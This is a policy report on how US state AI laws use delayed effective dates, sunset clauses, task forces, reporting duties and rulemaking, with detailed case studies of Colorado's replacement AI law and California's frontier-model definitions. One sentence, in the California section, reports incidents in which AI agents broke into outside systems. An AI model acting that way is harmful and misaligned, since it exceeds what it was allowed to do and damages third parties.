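# Review, task force and delayed-effect provisions in US state AI laws

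## What review and delay clauses are, and what happens if nobody acts

Since 2024 several US states have passed laws on artificial intelligence, and many include arrangements for changing them later. Some take effect a year or more after the governor signs them. Others create a study group, order an agency to suggest amendments each year, or expire on a fixed date. These arrangements have no standard name, so this report calls them "review and delay clauses". According to the law firm Cooley's *State AI Laws* (2026), many of the state AI laws of the past few years had been changed or delayed by April 2026.

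This report covers two kinds of law. The first regulates the use of software to help make decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Colorado passed the best-known example, Senate Bill (SB) 24-205, in May 2024 and replaced it with SB 26-189 in May 2026. The newer law covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), describes this as technology that processes personal data to produce an output, such as a score or a ranking, that helps someone make a decision about an individual.

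The other kind regulates companies that build the most powerful models. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, whose final version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Laws that put duties on companies are still uncommon. Around 9% of the AI bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) passed, and most of those dealt with government's own use of AI or with state investment.

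### Six devices and one question

An effective date is the day a statute, or part of one, becomes binding. A delayed effective date falls well after the law is signed, either because the legislature originally set it that way or because a later statute postponed it. The delay gives companies time to prepare and the legislature time to amend the law before it takes effect.

A sunset clause repeals a law, or abolishes a public body, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The dates are typically four to twelve years apart, according to *Sunset Legislation in the States*, and legislative staff or state auditors usually review the law or body first. They may recommend letting it expire, renewing it, or renewing it with changes.

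A task force is a temporary body that a statute creates to study an issue and report. It can recommend changes to the law but cannot make them. The Kansas Health Institute's *AI Legislative Advisory Body Evidence Table* (2026) lists such bodies, both enacted and proposed, and its entries for Alaska, Guam, Hawaii and Illinois all describe groups with no rulemaking or enforcement authority. Guam's timetable calls for three progress reports, a preliminary regulatory framework at twelve months, final recommendations at eighteen to twenty months, and dissolution at twenty-four months unless the legislature extends the group.

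California's SB 53 contains both a reporting duty and a recommendation power. A reporting duty requires an agency to send the legislature or governor a report by a set date, once or every year. Each year, starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report anonymized information about safety incidents, but it doesn't have to propose anything. A recommendation power lets an agency propose changes to the statute itself. The state's Department of Technology can do this for three of SB 53's definitions, but any update needs a vote of the Legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York combined the two. From 2028, its Department of Financial Services must send a yearly report that includes any recommended updates to the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for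 Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Rulemaking power lets an agency issue binding regulations without a new statute. In *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly found that the explanation people should receive after an adverse decision may vary by field, so it told the attorney general to settle the details by rule. The attorney general can specify what a lender must tell a rejected applicant but cannot abolish the lender's duty to explain. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to a new office within the Department of Financial Services.

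The quickest way to tell the devices apart is to ask what happens if the legislature does nothing.

| Device | If the legislature does nothing | A law that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed effective date | The law starts on the date | Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024 with a start date in February 2026 |
| Sunset clause | The law, clause or body ends on the date | New York's 2024 law on state agencies' use of AI, whose limits on replacing state workers end in July 2028 |
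| Task force | The law stays as it is | Colorado's HB 24-1468, with a report due by 1 February 2025 |
| Reporting duty | The law stays as it is | New York's RAISE Act, with a yearly report from 1 January 2028 |
| Recommendation power | The law stays as it is | California's SB 53, with yearly advice on definitions from 1 January 2027 |
| Rulemaking power | The agency can still make or change rules | Colorado's SB 26-189, with the attorney general's rules due by 1 January 2027 |

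Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* gives the Colorado start date and adds that the state later moved it to 30 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *NY Worker AI Protections to Sunset in 2028 Under Hochul Changes* (2024) gives the New York expiry date.

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary and permanent statutes differ only in what happens without further action. That difference is large because passing a bill is hard. A bill has to get through committee, both chambers (in every state except Nebraska) and the governor's desk, and opponents can stop it at any of those points. If a law has a delayed effective date, its opponents need a new bill to stop or change it before it takes effect, whereas a sunset clause means its supporters need one to keep it. Judge Guido Calabresi therefore objected that sunsets merely give the advantage of inertia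 to opponents of regulation, a criticism that Kysar (2011) takes up in *Lasting Legislation*. After a task force report or an agency recommendation, anyone who wants to change the law has to get a bill passed.

A sunset can also make a law stricter. Under Colorado's SB 26-189, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix it before suing. This requirement applies only to actions brought before 1 January 2030. If nobody extends it, companies lose the grace period but their duties continue.

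Legislatures often combine these provisions. HB 24-1468, the statute behind Colorado's task force, required the task force to meet at least five times and produce a report, and scheduled it to be abolished on 1 September 2027 after a sunset review (Plural, *HB 24-1468*, 2024). If legislators act on neither the report nor the review, the task force ends but the law it studied stays in place.

### A state's review of its law and a company's review of its framework

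In SB 53 and the RAISE Act, yearly review can also mean a company's review of its own safety framework, which is unrelated to amending the statute. Both laws require a large frontier developer to publish this framework, which describes how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and to review it at least once a year.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the two procedures in separate sections. In one, the company reviews its framework and updates it "as appropriate". The company can make a material change without any public body's approval, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework must also explain how the company will revisit it. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

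In the other section, the Department of Technology reviews recent evidence each year and advises the Legislature on whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit. Neither the department nor any company can change those definitions, so a developer could rewrite its framework every year without changing the statute Newsom signed. The Legislature could also amend the definitions to cover a company that had never written a framework.

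### The argument for review clauses

Forcing a legislature to revisit its decisions is an old idea. Gersen recounts that Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding because Congress would have to debate the army at least that often. The modern argument, as applied to AI, has four premises: the technology changes quickly, legislators know little about it when they vote, they will know more later, and they will act on what they learn. If all four hold, a law should come with a date or a procedure for revising it.

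Few people dispute that AI is changing quickly, and the California Legislature said so in SB 53's findings. It also warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The law firm Orrick noted in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that more models will cross a fixed training threshold as computing advances and investment grows, so a law for a few rich companies could come to cover many others. Kysar objects that none of this requires a special clause, because a legislature can amend any statute whenever it likes. Her example is the ban on HIV-positive foreigners entering the United States, which Congress wrote into statute in 1993 and removed in 2008 after scientific opinion had shifted. But a defender of sunset clauses could cite the same case, because the repeal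 took fifteen years.

The second premise also has support. According to *Flexible law*, a study of state legislatures, legislators take cues from lobbyists, committees, constituents and one another because they cannot study every bill, and they sometimes add a sunset to create a test period. Gersen adds that people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, so a new and vivid risk can provoke an overreaction that fades with time. Some of Colorado's legislators openly planned for revision. Representative Brianna Titone, vice-chair of the state's task force, said in Denver7's *Colorado's new artificial intelligence law will likely undergo changes before taking effect* that the drafters had left "plenty of room" for later fixes.

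However, the first version of a law passed under uncertainty may be right. If it is, Gersen concedes, a compulsory second vote takes effort just to keep a good law and gives its opponents another chance to end it. Kysar goes further, arguing that to use sunsets well, legislators would have to know in advance which of their laws rest on faulty information and how long to wait before checking, which is much of what they are presumed not to know.

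On the third premise, Gersen argues that the legislature's information at review is at least as good as it was at enactment, because the legislature still has the old evidence and may have gained more. If policy depended only on information, deciding in two stages would be more likely to produce the right law than deciding once.

The clause itself can distort the evidence. Taxpayers rush to use a tax cut that may soon lapse, so the response is larger than a lasting cut would produce. A company may put off costly changes if it expects an environmental rule to expire. Both examples appear in Gersen's article, and Kysar uses them against him. A delayed effective date has a more basic problem because nobody has to comply during the delay, so legislators hear predictions from companies and advocates but see no results. SB 53's incident reports are more useful here because they come from a law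 already in force. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) recommends planning for this from the start, in some cases by designing a rule so that the agency can easily test and adjust it. The essay also warns reviewers to count the costs of changing a rule as well as the benefits.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Gersen admits that legislators may give a temporary law little thought because it is temporary, in which case better information makes no difference. Kysar is more critical, arguing that interest groups lobby at every expiry date and that legislators, who profit from the lobbying, may ignore new evidence altogether. She draws on the states' experience with sunsets in the 1970s and early 1980s and on expiring federal tax breaks.

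Texas offers the best evidence that regular review can produce many concrete proposals. In its latest round, the state's sunset commission advanced 100 statutory reforms and 106 management directives, with estimated net savings of $135 million over five years, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026). But Texas has a permanent commission whose job is sunset review, and its system attaches a consequence to inaction. A yearly report on an AI law has no such commission or consequence behind it, and such reports can become outdated. A Colorado bill of February 2026, summarized by BillTrack50 (2026), proposed to remove reporting duties that agencies had already fulfilled, along with task forces set up to write outdated reports.

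The scholars are closer on AI than their titles suggest. Kysar's presumption against temporary laws is strongest where budget rules drive the expiry date, and she relaxes it for emergencies and experiments. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, replied that her case was compelling for tax but too broad elsewhere. A first attempt at regulating frontier models looks much more like an experiment than a tax break. But this debate is about laws that lapse if the legislature does nothing. Task forces, reporting duties and recommendation powers produce only information and advice, so they depend far more heavily on the fourth premise than a sunset does.

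### Why the calendar matters

Many state legislatures meet for only part of the year. Colorado's constitution limits the regular session to 120 days, and Texas holds a regular session only every other year. A bill that doesn't pass before a session ends usually has to wait for the next one, unless the governor calls a special session. The defaults in the table can therefore apply simply because the legislature ran out of time.

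Legislatures can act very close to a deadline. Colorado's SB 26-189 reached the Senate on 1 May 2026 and passed both chambers by 12 May. The governor signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the older law's start date. California's legislators approved SB 53 late on a Friday night as their session closed, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

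Proposals for advisory bodies also set deadlines. A proposed Kentucky task force would have reported by 21 November 2025, in time for committees to see its ideas before the 2026 session, but the resolution to create it died when the legislature adjourned. A similar proposal in Alaska would have required a report by 31 January 2026 and ended the task force two days later. The Kansas Health Institute still listed the proposal as pending on 13 February.

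## Delayed dates and a task force: Colorado, 2024 to 2026

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems used in important decisions about people. Developers, who build or sell such systems, and deployers, who use them, owed a duty of reasonable care, and the Act required annual impact assessments, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The Act aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavor people because of race, sex, age or another protected trait.

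Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 and asked legislators to change it before its duties took effect on 1 February 2026. They had more than twenty months to do so, but only one full regular session, in 2025.

### A task force with five months to report

On 6 June 2024 Polis also approved the statute that set up the task force, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* (2024). The task force had 26 seats and replaced an older one on facial recognition in state law. Seats went to legislators from both parties, the attorney general, the state's chief information officer, and representatives of developers, deployers, unions, civil liberties and disability groups, schools, police and the finance industry. The statute listed ten subjects for study, from the definition of "artificial intelligence system" to numerical benchmarks for measuring discrimination. It didn't mention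 SB 24-205, although that law became the task force's main subject.

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force met six times between 29 August 2024 and 31 January 2025, one more than the minimum. According to its *Report and Recommendations* (2025), members spent four of those meetings hearing presentations from industry, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, and from public-interest groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Consumer Reports. The only meeting listed as a discussion of recommendations was on 31 January, the day before the report was due.

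The five-page report sorts proposed amendments by how close the two sides were to agreement. A handful of "relatively minor" changes had apparent consensus, and the task force said legislators should adopt them unless someone raised a strong new objection. The report gives no examples of these changes, so legislators could not have drafted them from the report alone.

The task force thought the two sides could reach consensus with more time on other proposals, where both accepted that a concern was valid but disagreed about the fix. These included a clearer definition of "consequential decision", the lists of exemptions, the documents that developers must give deployers, and the timing of impact assessments.

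Other proposals were harder to agree on because they depended on compromises between different parts of the law. For instance, industry wanted to change the definition of algorithmic discrimination, but others' agreement might depend on what companies had to do to prevent it. Similarly, whether people would agree to change when companies report to the attorney general might depend on what companies told consumers directly.

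The last category, firm disagreement, included the questions that decided how strong the law would be: which systems it covered, whether companies owed a duty of care, and whether they got a chance to fix violations before being sued. The task force said it could make no substantive recommendation on these questions. Its general advice was that policymakers and interest groups should keep talking.

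### Two sessions in 2025 and a lawsuit in 2026

Legislators tried and failed to amend the Act in the 2025 regular session. In a special session that August, they considered four rival AI bills. The one that passed, SB25B-004, ended up changing only the Act's start date, from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The House had first voted for a start date of 1 October.

The five-month delay gave Colorado legislators the whole 2026 regular session, which runs from January to May, to replace the Act before it was due to take effect. Under the original date, the Act would have started a few weeks into the session.

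Polis convened a working group on AI policy in the fall of 2025. The replacement bill reflects the group's recommendations, according to the law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*.

Before that bill appeared, Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the Act in federal court on 9 April 2026 (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall*, 2026). The company argued that the discrimination provisions would force developers to alter their models' outputs to fit the state's preferred viewpoints, in breach of the First Amendment. It also cited due process, equal protection and the constitutional limits on state interference with interstate commerce. Two weeks later the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, the federal government's first move to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's executive order of December 2025.

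Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, said in a joint motion with xAI and the Justice Department, quoted by StateScoop, that the state did not intend to enforce the Act, or any replacement, until it had finished writing rules. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the parties' revised request on 27 April without finding the Act unconstitutional.

Legislators introduced SB 26-189 four days after the order. ComplianceHub, a compliance website, reports that the Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Polis signed it on 14 May, and its duties are set to begin on 1 January 2027.

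### What happened to the disputed items

The table compares the task force's list of firm disagreements with the signed text of SB 26-189.

| Item | What people disagreed about in February 2025 | What SB 26-189 did in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantial factor" | The definition that helps decide which systems the law covers | Replaced it with "materially influence": a system's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome |
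| Duty of care | Whether to keep it, drop it, or make it stricter or looser | Dropped it, while leaving existing anti-discrimination law in place |
| Small-business exemption | Whether to keep, shrink or expand a partial exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees | Included no exemption based on size |
| Chance to cure | Whether companies should get one | Gave companies 60 days, with an exception for knowing or repeated violations, until 1 January 2030 |
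| Trade secrets | How far the exemptions should go | Protected trade secrets, but required deployers to tell consumers when they withhold information |
| Appeal | How to revise the consumer's right | Provided human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Rulemaking and timing | What the attorney general could regulate, and possibly when the law should start | Required rules on two subjects, allowed others, and set a start date of 1 January 2027 |

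Industry got favorable terms on the duty of care and the chance to cure violations, but it lost the small-business exemption. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the new law applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits, whereas California's similar rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds.

The legislature dealt with all seven items, so the task force had correctly identified what a later bill would have to settle. But it had made no recommendations on them, so the comparison cannot show that the task force influenced how legislators settled them.

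The easier categories offer a slightly better test. The task force said that "consequential decision" needed a more specific definition, and SB 26-189 has a longer one with nine exclusions. It also contains new terms for the documents developers give deployers. However, industry and consumer groups had been raising these issues too, so the governor's working group could have learned of them without reading the report. The task force had also discussed changing when companies must do impact assessments, but legislators dropped the assessments altogether in SB 26-189.

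The task force may also have influenced SB 26-189 through its members. Senator Robert Rodriguez chaired the task force and was a lead sponsor of the bill. Two of the other three legislators on the task force, Representative Brianna Titone and Senator Mark Baisley, also sponsored it. They had spent months hearing the arguments, which may have helped them reach a deal, but nothing in the report or the statute confirms this. The legislative staff's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026) states only that the bill followed "several task forces".

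### Did the 2024 Act start on 30 June 2026?

The signed text of the new law leaves some doubt about whether the 2024 Act ever took effect, though most accounts hold that it never did. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), for example, wrote that the 2024 Act "will not take effect" because of the new law.

SB 26-189 repeals and replaces the 2024 provisions. Under its effective-date section, the bill takes effect on 1 January 2027, except for a few listed parts that took effect on passage. The repeal is not one of those parts, and the bill does not change the old start date of 30 June 2026. On a literal reading, the 2024 duties therefore took effect on 30 June and remain in force until the end of December, unless another statute passed in 2026 postponed them. The bill applies only to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, so it does not govern the six months in between.

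In practice, the court order kept anyone from enforcing those duties. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from starting enforcement or investigations over violations of the 2024 Act or of any replacement passed in the same session. The protection isn't limited to xAI, and it covers every violation up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. Under this order, the attorney general therefore can't act against a company for ignoring the 2024 Act in August 2026, even if Colorado eventually wins.

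The order binds only the attorney general. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that some people had argued the 2024 Act was ambiguous about whether private individuals could sue. The new law rules out any new right to sue. Someone harmed by a decision in the second half of 2026 could in theory try to sue under the old wording, but would first have to persuade a court that it allows private suits.

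*Colorado's AI Act was repealed and replaced by SB 26-189* (Braidwood, 2026), a guide by the head of a compliance company, gives a different date, 12 August 2026, as the new bill's "technical effective date". The signed text does not support this. A Colorado bill normally has to wait until 90 days after the session ends, which in 2026 would have meant 12 August, unless it has a safety clause declaring that the law is needed immediately. SB 26-189 has a safety clause and sets its own dates.

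The list of parts that took effect on passage appears to contain a drafting mistake. It includes both orders to write rules, as expected, but also subsection 6-1-1706(6), which is about adding parties to lawsuits. It omits the subsection just before that one, which gives the attorney general a general power to write rules, so that power takes effect only in January. The power covers the meaning of "materially influence", the most disputed definition in the law.

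### The rules due by 1 January 2027

Rulemaking was optional under the 2024 Act. SB 26-189 made it mandatory for what deployers must tell people after an adverse decision and for how people can correct their data and get a human review. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the work in the 2026–27 fiscal year, based on an estimate that it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

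The Colorado Department of Law began by asking about questions that legislators had left open. In *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), it asked what evidence would show that a system had materially influenced a decision, what makes human review meaningful, and which costs should count in deciding whether review is commercially reasonable. The department then filed draft rules on 11 August, together with rules for a separate new law on chatbots, and took comments until 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

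A revised draft followed on 6 October. It presumes that a system materially influenced a decision if its output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. A deployer can rebut this by showing, for example, that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer might reach the same conclusion as the software for separate reasons.

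The objection has some merit, because an accurate system and a careful reviewer will often agree. But only the deployer knows how its staff reached a decision. Without a presumption, a company could avoid the law by having an employee approve every score and say that the score made no difference. This is much the same dispute that the task force recorded under "substantial factor" in February 2025, but it has moved from the legislature to the attorney general.

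The Chamber also asked for duties under the rules to begin at least twelve months after the final version was published, or else for a grace period or staggered dates. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups in technology, banking and other industries also objected to the tight timetable. The revised draft kept the 1 January 2027 date. In a cover letter, the department said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw considered this too vague to plan around.

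On 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date, and no news of final rules had appeared by early December. ComplianceHub concluded that legislators could not change the date again, because their regular session does not start until 11 January. However, Colorado's last postponement was passed in a special session.

Enforcement is likely to start later than the duties do. Under the court order, xAI has 28 days after the final adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction. If the attorney general adopts them on the last permitted day, xAI can wait until 29 January to ask. Violations would then remain protected until 14 days after the court rules. Davis Wright Tremaine also warned in its analysis of the new law that xAI's challenge could delay the January start date for the duties.

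Legislators will have little time to learn from enforcement before the 60-day cure period expires on 1 January 2030. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on how many cases the state brought and how many companies got a chance to fix their violations. This reporting duty is in the same subsection as the cure period and expires with it, so legislators will have at most two reports when they decide whether to renew the cure period.

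### Did the delays repair the law or weaken it?

Polis and industry groups saw delay as time to repair a flawed law. Polis had asked for changes the day he signed it, and companies argued that they could not prepare for duties whose meaning was unsettled. The task force report supports part of this argument. The task force included consumer and civil rights advocates, yet its report recorded general agreement that several industry concerns were valid. Some later changes, such as the more detailed definition of a consequential decision, look like repairs.

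Consumer groups saw the delays as repeated chances to weaken the law. The best evidence for their view is that legislators removed the duty of care before it was ever enforced, when they could have clarified it, narrowed it or limited it to larger companies. The groups were still pressing for a stronger law in October 2026, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked the Department of Law to strengthen its rules.

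The new law is therefore clearer in places but much weaker against discrimination, since companies no longer have a specific duty to prevent it. The delays contributed to this by giving legislators time to replace the Act before it took effect, though legislators still had to vote for the replacement. If the Act had started on 1 February 2026, it would have been in force for more than two months when xAI sued, and legislators would have been taking away rights that people already had.

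The lawsuit and federal pressure are another possible explanation. They account well for the lack of enforcement, since the court order came directly out of xAI's case, and they may also help explain the speed and the lopsided votes. By late April, defenders of the 2024 Act knew that it would take effect without rules or enforcement and that the Justice Department opposed it. A narrower law may have looked like the best they could get.

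The xAI lawsuit and Trump's executive order explain the content of the new law less well. In February 2025, fourteen months before xAI sued, the task force had already recorded a dispute over whether to keep the duty of care. Polis had asked for changes in 2024 and convened the working group before Trump signed the order. Replacing the Act did not end the case, because the court order covers the new law and lets xAI challenge it.

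Federal pressure has continued. By July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, had issued a proposed policy statement on AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter summed up the agency's position in the title *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026).

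## Who may update the definition of a frontier model: California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In California, the main dispute has been over who may change the definition of a frontier model. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of the state's main frontier AI bills, and both set an initial threshold of 10^26 training operations. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have let a state agency change that threshold by regulation, while SB 53 only lets an agency recommend a change.

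### Why a fixed compute figure goes out of date

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, which makes compute a convenient legal test. But compute measures what goes into a model and is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

As developers spend more, more of them cross a fixed compute threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, cites a January 2025 projection that some 2026 models would use roughly 100 times the training compute of 2023 models, rising to 10,000 times by 2030. That is about 4.6-fold growth a year up to 2026 and 3.2-fold a year after that. If the largest training run of 2026 used 10^26 operations, the largest in 2030 would use 10^28. A company could then use a hundredth of the leader's compute and still reach the 10^26 threshold.

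Any count of the models already above 10^26 must rely partly on estimates, because SB 53 requires developers to publish details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute.

Strong models can fall below the compute threshold because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that needs 2 × 10^26 operations today would need only 5 × 10^25 in two years. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can also save compute. SB 53 counts a model's original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but its definition doesn't mention compute spent on a separate "teacher" model.

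No single threshold solves both problems, because a higher one would exempt companies that have fallen behind the frontier but also exempt models that are more efficient, and a lower one would do the reverse. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, takes a similar view. In a passage quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the report calls for mechanisms to update the thresholds and also "to change the metrics altogether". It cites the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations but lets the regulator consider other evidence, such as test results or the number of users.

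### SB 1047: an agency, a board and a cost test

In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the power to update SB 1047's definition. At that stage the bill created a Frontier Model Division, supervised by a five-member board. The committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes a division that would have charged fees, accredited auditors and, from 2027, set new compute figures every year.

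By August the bill no longer included the division. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), had the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, write the regulations and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside it. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee two more members. Members could not have held a financial interest in a company the board regulated. But they would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, so the governor could have removed an appointee over a vote.

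The agency would have had to issue its first regulations by 1 January 2027 and new ones every year after that. The regulations would have set two computing thresholds, one for training a model from scratch (initially 10^26 operations) and one for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered (initially 3 × 10^25 operations). No regulation could have taken effect until the board approved it. If the agency had missed the first deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force.

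Besides meeting the compute test, a covered model had to cost more than $100 million to train, at average cloud prices when training began. The agency could not change that amount. The committee offered this as reassurance in June 2024, writing that only future legislation could do so.

As computing gets cheaper, SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold, rather than its threshold of 10^26 operations, determines which models are covered. Suppose, for illustration, that cloud computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations then costs $100 million, so the two thresholds are equivalent. If the price halves, that run costs $50 million, and SB 1047 would cover only models trained with more than 2 × 10^26 operations. At a tenth of the original price, the cutoff would rise to 10^27 operations without any official deciding to change it. Yearly inflation adjustments would also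 have raised the dollar threshold.

The agency could not have reversed this, because once computing became cheap enough, changing the compute figure could narrow the law but not widen it. At ten cents per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^25 operations costs $1 million, so lowering the figure to 10^25 would have covered no additional developers. Raising it above 10^27 would have exempted more of them.

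### What the veto message asked for

Newsom objected to the kind of threshold the bill used. In the veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces at length, he wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

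Newsom called adaptability "critical" and said that any framework must keep pace with the technology. SB 1047's yearly regulations would have only partly addressed this, because the agency could have changed the compute threshold but could not have covered a cheap, specialized model, however dangerous it proved to be. SB 53, which Newsom signed, is open to much the same objection because it relies on compute and revenue.

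### How SB 53 moved from rules to advice

An earlier draft of SB 53 kept binding updates to the definition but gave them to the elected attorney general. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a July hearing, the draft defined a "large developer" until 2027 as anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The committee proposed adding a revenue test of $100 million. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general could have redefined the term by regulation every year, and the old definition would have continued if the attorney general did nothing.

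This power was broader than SB 1047's in one respect, because the attorney general could have replaced the compute test. But only a new statute could have brought in poorly funded developers or developers well behind the frontier. An attorney general who concluded that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk had to report promptly to the Legislature with a proposal.

Amendments of 5 September removed the power and instead required the California Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations. The committee listed this among changes meant "to address opposition concerns". Other changes raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet had both opposed the bill unless legislators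 amended it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

The expert group's report doesn't settle which version was better. The passage the committee quotes calls for a way to update definitions but doesn't specify whether an agency or the Legislature should make the final decision.

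### What section 22757.14 asks the department to do

The California Department of Technology gives its yearly advice under section 22757.14 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which it reproduces on its website. The stated aim of the three definitions under review is that "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources.

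SB 1047 told its agency to target models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. SB 53's aims focus on advanced, well-funded development, so they fit a dangerous distilled model from a small company poorly. The committee did write that the department could recommend criteria based on a model's capabilities, but section 22757.14 has no counterpart to the attorney general's duty to warn the Legislature about smaller developers.

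The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that fits SB 53's purposes. A weak federal definition would therefore not automatically displace California's. Congress has not yet enacted a frontier AI law that defines the term. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious frontier AI bills before Congress in early December, none of which would override stronger state laws.

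The department collected public comments through an online form and promised to review only those that arrived before 1 June 2026. It asked about each definition separately and said it might publish all the responses with the senders' names. Its page showed no responses in May, while the form was still open. The state's register of agency reports listed no filing under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* as of August, and no news of a report had appeared by early December.

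### A worked example: counting research spending

On 18 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Governor Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to consult national experts and recommend amendments to the state's AI safety laws. The order called for a new definition of "critical safety incident" but did not mention the definition of a frontier model.

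The resulting report addressed coverage anyway. Its position was that heavy investment in AI research and development should make a company a large frontier developer regardless of revenue. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, agreed in a statement included in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026).

Under SB 53, a start-up that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, so it must publish basic facts about its models and report serious incidents. If the start-up had $40 million in revenue last year and spent $2 billion of investors' money on research, it doesn't have to publish a safety framework, because its revenue is far below $500 million. The start-up would meet a second test for large developers if the department considered one based on spending more than $500 million on AI research in the preceding year.

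| What the department must consider | How the spending test would fare |
|---|---|
| Similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules | There is no enacted federal definition to align with. The EU's AI Act lets the regulator consider the estimated cost of training, which is a narrower measure |
| Input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government | AVERI supports the idea. Well-funded start-ups with little revenue would have the most reason to object |
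| Whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them | Good, because a company knows last year's spending before it starts a new training run |
| How simple the test is to apply | Weaker than revenue, because the law would have to say whether salaries, data and purchased chips count |
| Whether outsiders can check the answer | Poor, because private companies rarely publish full accounts and public ones may not separate AI from other research |

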